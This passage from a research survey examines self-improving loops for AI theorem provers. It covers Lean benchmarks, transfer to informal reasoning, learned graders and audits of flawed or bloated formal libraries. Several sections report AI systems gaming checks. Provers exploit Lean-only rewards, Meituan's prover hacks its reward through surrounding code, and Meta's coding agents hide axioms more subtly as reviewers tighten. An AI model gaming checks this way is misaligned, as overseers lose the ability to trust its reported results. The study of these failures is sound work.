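The array example came from Verina, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The median reference program is nine lines long, and the median specification is four. Ye and colleagues score programs, specifications and proofs separately. In 2025, the best general-purpose model they tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct programs for 72.6 percent of the tasks and good specifications for 52.3 percent, but with one attempt at each, it proved only 4.9 percent of the reference programs correct. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialist in mathematical proof, proved 11.2 percent. With up to 64 rounds of revision based on Lean's error messages, the best result was 20.1 percent.

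Specialized systems have since nearly solved the proof task. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's system settled 96.8 percent of the 189 specifications, proving 160 correct and 23 false. So about one item in eight was faulty, even though people had built the benchmark with unusual care. At least two of its authors had reviewed every item, and every reference program had passed its tests.

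Axiom's score is higher still, at 187 of 189, according to a secondhand summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*. If Harmonic's 23 disproofs are right, nobody can prove more than 166 of the original statements, so Axiom's total must include disproofs or come from a corrected version of the benchmark. The result is impressive for proofs about small programs, but it isn't evidence of a flywheel because a single score doesn't show what repeated training contributed.

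General-purpose models now also score far above the 4.9 percent. The closest recent comparison is from a related benchmark in which the model receives a Lean specification and writes both the program and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a tool for searching Mathlib and allowed up to 50 model calls per task. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent of 423 tasks with no extra training. For problems of this size, a company may not need its own loop of verified data to get excellent results.

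Tan built a second benchmark for larger software, based on a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. The benchmark's tasks depend on code and lemmas spread across a whole repository. In May 2026, Tan described the first results as weak. Good training data for work at this scale would need to include large, connected programs, which these experiments have barely begun to generate.

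### How many productive cycles

None of the experiments with code shows more than a few productive cycles. The fixed-budget comparison by Wilf and colleagues stops at five rounds. Formal Disco also ran five rounds of self-training in Dafny and Verus, and only two in Frama-C. The self-play experiments in mathematics ran for about 50 to 200 cycles, and their improvement slowed, so steady improvement over five rounds is weak evidence that it would continue through the fiftieth.

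Formal Disco probably comes closest to a growth ratio above 1. Each Qwen run had a budget of up to 30,000 attempts, and the share that succeeded generally rose from round to round, so the supply of verified programs should have grown too. But a rising success rate can increase the supply only so far. Claude's initiator succeeded 23 percent of the time in Dafny, so even a perfect one would produce only about four times as many programs from the same number of attempts. Any further growth would require more attempts. Formal Disco also doesn't report benchmark gains after each round, so most of the useful data may have come early.

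New problems may be easier to find for code than for mathematics. GitHub has millions of projects whose READMEs could suggest themes for new problems, while AlphaProof needed a million mathematical problems that people had already written. But a README doesn't supply a specification, so someone would have to check that the generated specifications were worthwhile.

Longer experiments would not need an especially large amount of compute. One Formal Disco run with Qwen took 8 to 12 hours on a machine with four GPUs, so 50 runs would take about two and a half to three and a half weeks, plus training time between rounds.

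## Tests of transfer to informal reasoning and ordinary coding

A loop could keep producing better provers without improving a model's other abilities. The claim that verified data leads to general self-improvement therefore depends on transfer, which is improvement on kinds of tasks absent from the training data. The tasks that matter most here are mathematics in ordinary language and everyday programming.

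A clean test would train two copies of the same model, one on formal proofs and the other on an equal amount of other data, and compare them on informal tasks after every cycle. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The few controlled tests that exist mostly compare a finished prover with the model it started from or with a closely related model.

### Provers and the models they came from

*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover from the Kimina family with the Qwen math model it was fine-tuned from, on ordinary math problems solved in natural language. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* similarly compares Meituan's prover with a general reasoning model that the company built from the same base.

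| Models | Test | General model | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina | MATH | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Kimina | AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| Kimina | AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |
| LongCat | AIME 2025 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| LongCat | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| LongCat | LiveCodeBench (ordinary coding) | 82.8% | 81.8% |

The Kimina prover did worse on every measure. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the single-attempt drop is less than two problems, but the prover also scored lower with four, eight and 16 attempts.

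Liang and colleagues blame the reward. If it depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, a model can earn it by splitting a goal into trivial pieces and finishing each with an automatic tactic. In their example, a 2019 IMO problem asked for all functions on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, worked out that f had to be linear and then which linear functions fit. DeepSeek's largest prover mostly substituted many values into the equation and passed the results to a tactic. The example describes well how provers behave, but it compares models from different companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The Kimina experiment doesn't either, because that prover is a distilled model.

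Ordinary forgetting is a simpler explanation, since a model that trains almost entirely on Lean gets little practice at anything else. The LongCat results fit this, because Meituan mixed conversation, science, coding and other general data into the prover's training, and the losses were small. The prover scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower than the general model on six of eight general tests and about half a point higher on the other two. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes "a significant leap" in informal reasoning over the general model in its introduction, but its results section reports that formal training led to a loss. General data seems to protect a model's other abilities, and there is little sign that formal data improved them.

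DeepSeek trained its V3 model, Prover-V2 and the general reasoning model R1 from the same base, which allows a third comparison. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal algebra problems, also measured how often each model's natural-language reasoning was correct. Prover-V2 did about as well as V3 and worse than R1. When it reviewed its work, it often started again or changed its wording without changing the logic. So training for general reasoning improved informal mathematics much more than training for proofs did.

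Specialization can also damage skills that the loop needs. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, found that specialized provers frequently ignored instructions to define data structures and instead tried to fit the whole problem into one theorem. They were good at manipulating already formalized expressions but struggled to write a formal definition from a description. A loop with such a prover would need another model to write its new statements.

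### Abilities that come back

Some of this damage is easy to reverse. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2 in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*. Its developers had made it by fine-tuning the general model Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million formal examples. On one part of a standard test, the model made correct calls to outside tools, such as weather services and databases, 89.4 percent of the time before the fine-tuning and 4.6 percent after it.

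The team then trained the prover on just 100 examples of searching Mathlib while writing a proof, and its score on the general test rose to 83.8 percent. The test used unfamiliar tools and a different format, so this is transfer from Lean to other tasks. The quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it. But the model only regained something that Qwen3-32B could already do, and Qwen3-32B had written the tool-use part of the 100 examples. The recovery was also incomplete. When given a tool that was irrelevant to the task, Qwen3-32B correctly avoided using it 80 percent of the time, compared with only 22 percent for the retrained prover.

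*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a much larger gain on informal problems. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of ordinary math problems, rose from 13 to 55 percent, but it stopped recognizing true theorems. Reinforcement learning with a different reward for abstaining then raised its recognition of true theorems to 66 percent, compared with 27 percent before fine-tuning, although the training data still contained no true theorems. The MATH-500 gain is encouraging, but the model started from a very low score and may partly have learned how to present an answer.

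### Checked steps as lessons in grading

The best evidence for transfer comes from training models to grade reasoning. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer, a method for training process reward models, which score each step of a solution. FoVer uses a formal tool to label the steps instead of human annotators, who are expensive and often disagree.

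Suppose a problem states that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. A model correctly derives B from A and "A implies B", but then derives C from B and "A implies B" instead of "B implies C". The solver Z3 finds the mistake by looking for a case in which the premises used are true and the conclusion is false. The team used Z3 to label 20,000 steps of formal logic and the proof assistant Isabelle to label another 20,000 steps from proofs about grade-school math problems. Half of the steps were wrong.

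They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on these labels and tested them as graders of solutions written in ordinary language. In one test, the grader had to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Its score (area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) rose from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen. In the other main test, the grader picked the best of seven solutions. The gains on math benchmarks were smaller, from 53.0 to 54.7 percent for Llama and from 64.8 to 66.2 percent for Qwen.

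Llama also improved on three puzzles quite unlike the training data, about schedules, shuffled objects and sorting words. Its average on them rose from 74.0 to 80.0 percent, but its score on a broad test of non-mathematical knowledge fell from 56.8 to 54.8 percent. Qwen's scores on these tasks hardly changed. The baseline models had no training as graders, so some of the improvement could come from learning how to grade. However, FoVer's graders generally did as well as or better than graders trained on human or estimated labels on the unfamiliar puzzles, which helps to answer this objection.

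The experiment on the amount of data is less encouraging for a flywheel, because Llama did about as well with 10,000 labeled steps as with all 40,000. Kamoi and colleagues also found that formal labels can make a grader too strict. One grader marked down a solution for rounding 5.444... to 5.44 in an intermediate step, although the rounding didn't affect the answer. FoVer ran only one round of training, on graders, so it doesn't show that training a model on its own proofs makes it better at solving informal problems.

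An earlier project did train models to reason. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that builds chains of logical deductions and expresses them in English. The program fills these chains with random content, so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world, and adds misleading facts that almost support the conclusion. The team trained two Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 examples. The 70-billion-parameter model's average score on 31 benchmarks rose from 60.0 to 64.4 percent. Its math score rose from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, and its coding score rose from 46.2 to 52.4 percent.

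These gains needed a training method that keeps the model's weights close to their original values. Without it, the models did worse than with no extra training, probably because invented facts displaced real ones. The design of the examples also mattered. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the new corpus raised the average by 4.1 points, while an older one with only two deduction rules and a small vocabulary raised it by 0.2. Programs generated both corpora by rules of logic, so correctness alone doesn't make examples useful. Current models are already much better at math and coding than these 2024 models, so the same exercises might help them much less.

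### Axiom's mathematics model and software

When Menlo Ventures announced its investment in Axiom, it reported "early but striking signs of transfer learning" into software verification. It said the model had trained only on logic, with no exposure to software engineering, computers or code. The announcement gives no scores and doesn't name a test or describe the model Axiom started from.

The starting model matters because many provers begin as language models already trained on a lot of code. AlphaProof's network, for example, was trained on code and mathematical text before it was trained on any formal proofs. If Axiom did something similar, Menlo's statement can be true only of the later training. Lean is also a programming language, so a model that writes Lean proofs is already writing a kind of code.

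Some transfer from mathematics to software verification in Lean is plausible, because many proofs about programs need the same induction and case analysis as mathematical proofs. The Verina results also suggest such transfer, since Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialized for mathematics, proved more of the benchmark's programs correct than OpenAI's o3 did.

But sharing a language doesn't guarantee transfer, even within mathematics. *OptProver* (2026) describes a prover trained on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best solution. With one attempt at each problem, it solved 31 general college problems on ProofNet, up from 21 before the training. *Ineq-Comp* (2025), by contrast, fine-tuned a prover on about 8,000 proofs of inequalities built from simpler ones. The prover got much better at inequalities of the same type, but made no meaningful progress on unfamiliar combinations or algebraic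 rearrangements. It kept its score on miniF2F, so forgetting doesn't explain the failure.

If Axiom's result holds up, it would show that practice on mathematical theorems helps a model prove theorems about programs, but not that the model can write a good specification, design a program or fix a bug in Python. Axiom could test those skills by training a model only on mathematical proofs and publishing its scores on each task before and after. The LongCat prover's one-point deficit on LiveCodeBench gives no reason to expect a large gain in ordinary coding.

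### A loop with a learned grader

A developer who mainly wants better informal reasoning can train on it directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which one model writes proofs in natural language and another grades them, without a proof assistant.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained the grader to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and rewarded it more the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

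A grader could get this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for made-up reasons. So the team trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in a grader's report exist and justify its score. When they added this assessment to the reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

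The proof writer also has to grade its own work. Its reward, for an answer in the right format, is:

```text
reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-review
```

A correct proof with an accurate review scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if its review describes the faults accurately, and 0 if the review rates the proof as perfect. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

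As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader needs new examples. The system grades each new proof many times and has the meta-verifier check every report of a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough reports, the proof gets the lowest score they support. If it confirms none, the proof gets a score of 1. The system sends unclear cases to human experts or drops them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labeling, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with expert judgment.

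The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The results took a lot of computing, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 reviews of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues report results only for the final model, so nobody can tell how much each training round added or whether the gains were shrinking. But the project shows that a loop can produce excellent mathematics without a formal checker, although this one needed expert labels to get started.

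Training in ordinary language may also help with formal proof. In *ProofGap* (2026), models filled in single missing steps of Lean proofs, with eight attempts at each. The weakest general-purpose model succeeded on 65.0 percent of the steps and the best specialized prover on 39.6 percent. That prover had only 7 billion parameters, and differences in size and age could explain much of the gap. On whole proofs, however, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* found that specialized provers did much better than the general models it tested.

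A learned grader has one advantage over Lean: it reads the problem as people wrote it, so there is no translation to get wrong. But it is much easier to fool. Lean's kernel applies fixed rules to every step, while a neural network estimates whether a proof is right and will accept some wrong ones. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards the proof-writing model for finding them. In DeepSeek's system, a worthless proof that fools both the grader and the meta-verifier can earn the full reward of 1, about four times what the model gets for admitting the faults.

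Repeated grading helps only if the grader's mistakes vary from one review to the next. If each review has an independent 5 percent chance of catching an error, the error has about a 4 percent chance of passing all 64 reviews. But an error that the grader cannot detect will pass any number of reviews. The writer and grader may well miss the same kinds of errors, because DeepSeek starts each round of writer training from the grader's weights.

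Lean-based rewards can also have loopholes. When Meituan's prover exploited one, Meituan fixed it with an ordinary program that inspects the code around a theorem. A learned grader's blind spots are harder to find and fix, because someone has to notice that a convincing proof is wrong and then retrain the grader, which may still miss the next wrong proof.

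## Audits of what proof checkers accept

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem it is named for. The soundness of training data depends on how often this happens and whether anyone can detect it. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends asking of an AI-written proof whether the Lean statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the expected axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it.

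Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* shows why compiling isn't enough. Sonny wrote seven tiny Lean files, six of them misleading, and all built successfully. The table takes its first four examples from those files and adds a real fault in Lean's kernel.

| What goes wrong | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement has a different meaning | 2 + 2 = 5, in a number system with only one number | Reading the statement |
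| A definition is wrong | 1 counts as prime | Reading the definition |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | 2 + 2 = 5, from an added axiom | Lean's list of the axioms used |
| The build skips the kernel | 2 + 2 = 5, with a debugging setting on | Running the stored proof through a kernel |
| The kernel has a bug | A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture | An up-to-date independent kernel |

Software can automate the last three checks. The first two require someone to understand the mathematics.

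### Statements and definitions

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ a b c n : Nat, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. The two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, and would only reject an attempt to prove it.

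A Lean file can also contain a correct theorem that isn't the advertised one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of the 290, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never described the code as covering every main theorem, but a program that counted each paper with compiling Lean code as verified would overcount.

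Definitions are harder to check because there can be so many of them. Here is a faulty definition of a prime number, similar to one of Sonny's:

```lean
def MyPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

If a definition of a prime number requires every divisor of n to be 1 or n, but doesn't require n to be at least 2, then 1 is prime. Many theorems about primes remain true under this definition. Others fail, such as the theorem that every number has only one prime factorization, since 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Trying to prove familiar theorems is therefore a useful test of a definition, though it works less well when the definition makes them too easy to prove.

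Reading all the code that a formal statement depends on may be impractical. Buzzard points to a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Someone has to trust or check those lines before considering a proof.

There is also no general program for detecting bad translations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This doesn't mean translations of ordinary textbooks usually fail. Bastounis et al. also show that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. A Lean proof can establish a theorem by a different argument, so it may be excellent training data for a prover even if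 it doesn't check the written argument.

### Axioms and skipped checks

Lean lets people assume a statement by declaring it an axiom, or leave a gap in a proof with a placeholder called `sorry`. Both are useful during a long project. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it uses only through other lemmas, and any gap appears in the same list. A training system can therefore reject proofs that use anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

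The list of axioms a proof uses can change even when the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line proof that used two of Lean's three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because Lean had started to fill in one step differently. A filter should therefore allow all three instead of checking that the list matches an old copy.

Sonny's file that skipped the kernel had a clean axiom list, but both kernels Sonny used to recheck the stored proof rejected it. Bugs elsewhere in Lean can also make a proof look checked. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding one in Lean's code for extracting parts of text strings. The bug made Lean display its usual checkmarks beside a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the kernel's rules were not at fault.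 Lean's developers have patched it.

### The kernel fault of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no placeholders and Lean accepted it.

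*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the problem to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. The type is nested if its values can sit inside another structure, as when each tree contains a list of smaller trees. When converting such a type into a simpler one, the kernel dropped parameters that the type declared but never used, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

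On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, and a patched version came out the same day.

Kumar's proof had also passed a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the official kernel's bug, but the week-old copy that checked the proof had a different one, already fixed in the latest version, and the proof exploited both. Another checker, lean4lean, had the official kernel's bug because its developer had copied that part of the design. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), that bug could also get a false proof past comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be intended to deceive.

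The postmortem identifies no genuine theorem whose proof depended on the bug, but it doesn't describe a systematic recheck of existing proofs. Accidental damage was unlikely because the part of Lean that processes ordinary code catches the invalid expression. A proof could reach the bug only through metaprogramming, in which a Lean program builds code and sends it directly to the kernel. This is more reassuring for Mathlib than for a training run in which a model can write arbitrary code.

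In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against large kernels and the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases, in which an OpenAI model specialized in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda had caught all of them. But the Lean Language Reference release notes describe a false proof that got past both the official kernel and nanoda. A second kernel is clearly useful, but developers can't multiply two small failure rates as if the kernels failed independently, because a capable model can look for a false proof that both accept.

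Lean's developers have since made rechecking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a project with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under the supervision of Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. A bug in the compiler that turns it into machine code could still make it fail, so Breitner also used AI to produce a Rust version. De Moura warns that the current method of external checking doesn't scale to the largest AI-written projects, which run to tens of millions of lines.

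Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, because AI models had become very good at looking for them. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The reward hacking in Meituan's prover used the code surrounding a theorem. For now, wrong statements and weak checks around the kernel probably account for far more bad training data than kernel bugs do.

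### Errors in Meta's textbooks

In May 2026, Meta released one of the largest sets of machine-translated mathematics, a Lean version of material from 26 textbooks. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents, mainly running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote about 500,000 lines of code. The code compiles, but by the team's own evaluation, the agents successfully formalized only 2,855 of 4,007 textbook statements, or 71.3 percent. The success rate ranged from 40 percent in a course on representations of Lie groups to 99 percent in introductory real analysis.

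Three language-model judges did most of this evaluation. They scored faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality from 0 to 5, and a statement needed at least 3 on each to pass. A theorem could count as a success even if it relied on another textbook result whose proof still had a gap, because the gap counted against that other result.

Mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed one book, Richard Stanley's *Topics in Algebraic Combinatorics*. They commented on about 50 definitions and results and marked two theorems as "Not ok". Both theorems relied on added axioms for the difficult part. One also used a definition of an eigenvector that did not exclude the zero vector, which satisfies the defining equation for every eigenvalue.

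At least three other results differed from the book in content. One assumed a formula it should have proved, another stated a more general fact than the book did, and a third left out a group action that was part of the theorem. Counting only the two rejected results gives an error rate of about 4 percent, while counting all five gives about 9 percent. The agents also corrected some mistakes in the book, including a false theorem that needed an extra assumption. The reviewers judged most of the work solid but found the hardest statements unfaithful.

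That review probably gives too favorable a picture of the whole collection, because Stanley's book was among the shortest and the automated judges had passed 95 percent of its statements. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* later described the 26-book project as "riddled with errors", citing a discussion among Lean users, but gave no count. The review and this description could both be accurate, since the agents had failed on more than a quarter of the textbook statements by Meta's own measure.

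How the errors arose is more worrying for a training loop. Some agents gave a complicated object, such as a manifold, an oversimplified definition, which affected every theorem built on it. Others weakened theorems or hid axioms deep in the code. When Rammal and colleagues made the reviewing agents stricter, the agents writing the code hid axioms in increasingly subtle ways.

Ordinary software can find signs of some of these faults. Meta's evaluation maps which statements depend on which others and flags ten suspicious patterns, such as a theorem whose proof merely returns one of its own assumptions. These patterns also have legitimate uses, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

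### Error rates in training sets

Direct measurements of training sets are scarce, and the available figures measure different things. Dong and Ma's sample suggests that nearly half of LeanWorkbook may be unprovable, while Harmonic disproved 12 percent of the specifications in Verina. When Artificial Wasteland audited the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages, six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

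Unprovable statements never enter a training set of accepted proofs. Mistranslations that make a theorem easier do enter it, and filtering can make them more common. Suppose a model translates 1,000 theorems and gets 700 right. Of the 300 bad translations, 150 are false and 150 have become trivial. The prover then proves 20 percent of the faithful statements and all of the trivial ones:

| Kind of statement | Before proving | Accepted proofs |
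|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 700 | 140 |
| Mistranslated and false | 150 | 0 |
| Mistranslated and trivial | 150 | 150 |
| Share mistranslated | 30% | 52% |

These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever a prover does better on easy statements than on hard ones. In this example, Lean removes every false statement, yet mistranslations rise from 30 to 52 percent of the data. An error rate measured before proving may therefore badly understate the rate among the proofs a model trains on.

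### When a misstated theorem does harm

Mistranslated statements may still be harmless to a prover. Lean would accept a proof that Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, using zeros as the counterexample. That proof correctly answers the question as written, and it teaches the prover the useful habit of trying small values before attempting a general argument. AlphaProof's developers relied on the same reasoning when they trained on millions of translations without requiring them to be faithful.

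In a library, the same example misleads people by its name. If developers pair its Lean statement with the original English to train a translator, the translator learns a wrong translation.

The risk is greatest when a model is rewarded for proving statements it wrote itself. Suppose the prover succeeds on 5 percent of attempts at a faithful translation and 90 percent of attempts at one that omits the difficult part. The weak translation earns the reward 18 times as often, so training favors it, and the model can get steadily worse at stating what people asked for even if every proof is valid. Weak specifications caused the same problem in the experiments with verified code.

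Meta's agents did not learn from a reward during the project, so their behavior shows what can happen even without pressure from a reward. If a developer trained the next model on everything the reviewers had approved, that model would also learn from the tricks they missed. One remedy is to finalize the statements before the prover starts and forbid it to change them. The statements still have to be judged, and if another language model judges them, the training loop can be no more reliable than that model's judgments.

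### Correct data that teaches little

Even when every statement is correct, a set of verified proofs may contain much less information than its size suggests. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) examined this with a program that shortens Lean proofs. The program processed about 36,000 files and recorded 33,402 successful edits. Lean verified the edits, none of which changed a theorem's statement, and they can serve as training examples for a model that improves proofs.

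The two sources set aside for training supplied 27,517 edits, but 9,842 of them, or 36 percent, exactly repeated another edit. Removing the duplicates leaves 17,675, so a raw count can be misleading. The 36 percent figure is for edits, not whole proofs, and doesn't carry over directly to a prover's training set. The slides for a talk on Meta's project, also titled *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026), acknowledge that formalizing most of the books separately risks duplication.

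Many proofs also contain steps that do nothing. Slightly more than half of the distinct edits in LeanPolish deleted unused, ineffective or unreachable material. The amount that the program could remove in one run varied greatly with the source:

| Source of proofs | Reduction in length |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, miniF2F problems | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large workbook | 5.5% |
| Axiom's prover, Putnam 2025 | 1.3% |
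| Part of Mathlib, written by people | 0.27% |

These estimates of bloat are low because the program makes only certain local edits. Rewriting whole proofs can remove far more. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. In *sloplib*, a discussion from February, Buzzard (2026) expected AI-written proofs to be about ten times too long.

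Bloat makes line counts a poor measure of a company's data. A model trained on proofs full of unused steps may also learn to write them, which takes extra compute both in training and in generating new proofs. But the shortest proof isn't always the best one to train on. Achim found Mathlib's compact proofs a poor guide to solving problems, and a proof that spells out its intermediate steps may teach a model more than one that finishes with a single powerful tactic. Removing facts that a proof never uses is much safer than compressing its reasoning.

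Trivial theorems similarly add to the count, as the long "or" statements did in the self-play runs by Bailey and colleagues. Lean accepts a valid proof even if the theorem is pointless.

Bourigault's most interesting finding concerns selection effects, which are patterns that come from how a search collected its data. To shorten a step, the program tries a fixed list of 15 tactics in order and stops at the first acceptable one that works. If `ring` fails, then `abel` fails, and then `norm_num` succeeds, the program records two failures and a success and never tries the remaining tactics.

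One model trained on such records predicted which tactic works with 100 percent accuracy. But the successful tactic is always the last one tried, so a rule that picks the tactic that comes latest in the menu also scores 100 percent, without using the mathematics. Training on this data therefore rewards a model for learning the order of the menu, even though every label is correct.

The remedy was to test every tactic on the menu at every step, which added only 10 to 30 percent to the search time. A model trained on the new data chose the best tactic 70.1 percent of the time. It did so 51.0 percent of the time when Bourigault hid the goal to be proved, and the best model without this training did so 36.9 percent of the time. So the model learned some mathematics from the better data, but much of its score still came from patterns unrelated to the goal.

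Testing models only at places where the program had already found an edit created a second shortcut. About 40 percent of those edits were deletions, and a marker in the prompt identified them. On miniF2F proofs, a rule that used no model and deleted the text whenever the marker appeared succeeded at 36.8 percent of the places. A trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 86.7 percent. On the harder edits, which replaced one tactic with another, the trained model succeeded 79.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent for the same model given four examples instead of training. The training clearly worked, but the model was learning to imitate the program at places the program had chosen.

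Expert iteration has a similar bias, because its data contains only what the current prover tried and managed to prove. LeanPolish also gives reason to doubt that a model trained to imitate a search will outperform it. After training on LeanPolish's data, a model that rewrote 19 whole proofs of Putnam problems shortened them by an average of 5.5 percent, up from 2.8 percent before. On miniF2F, running the original program repeatedly until it found nothing more to shorten cut proofs by 27.5 percent, more than any combination of program and neural model that Bourigault tested there.

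## Observation: formal libraries written by AI in 2026

Bloat and doubtful statements haven't slowed the production of formal mathematics. Between early September and early November 2026, Anthropic and Axiom released three Lean projects that together contain about 72 million lines, roughly 33 times as many as Mathlib. These projects show that AI systems can produce verified code in bulk. A flywheel also requires developers to train models on that code or build later projects on it, and there is little public evidence of either.

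### Three large projects

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier number theory. Buzzard has led an effort to formalize a more modern proof in Lean since 2024, and mathematicians expected the job to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a version of Wiles's proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The agents ran on a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

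The agents used Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who now works at Anthropic. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, so an agent can see what still needs a proof. Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents planned on one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

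In October, Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes 24 days of work by dozens of AI agents directed by engineers and mathematicians. In 34 places, the project had to resolve a noteworthy problem in the published record. Axiom's wider count, reported by Quanta Magazine, was 96 minor errors in 47 papers.

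A week later, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof in November with more agents and a newer model.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Time | Agents and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, for comparison | 2.2 million | years | more than 750 human contributors |
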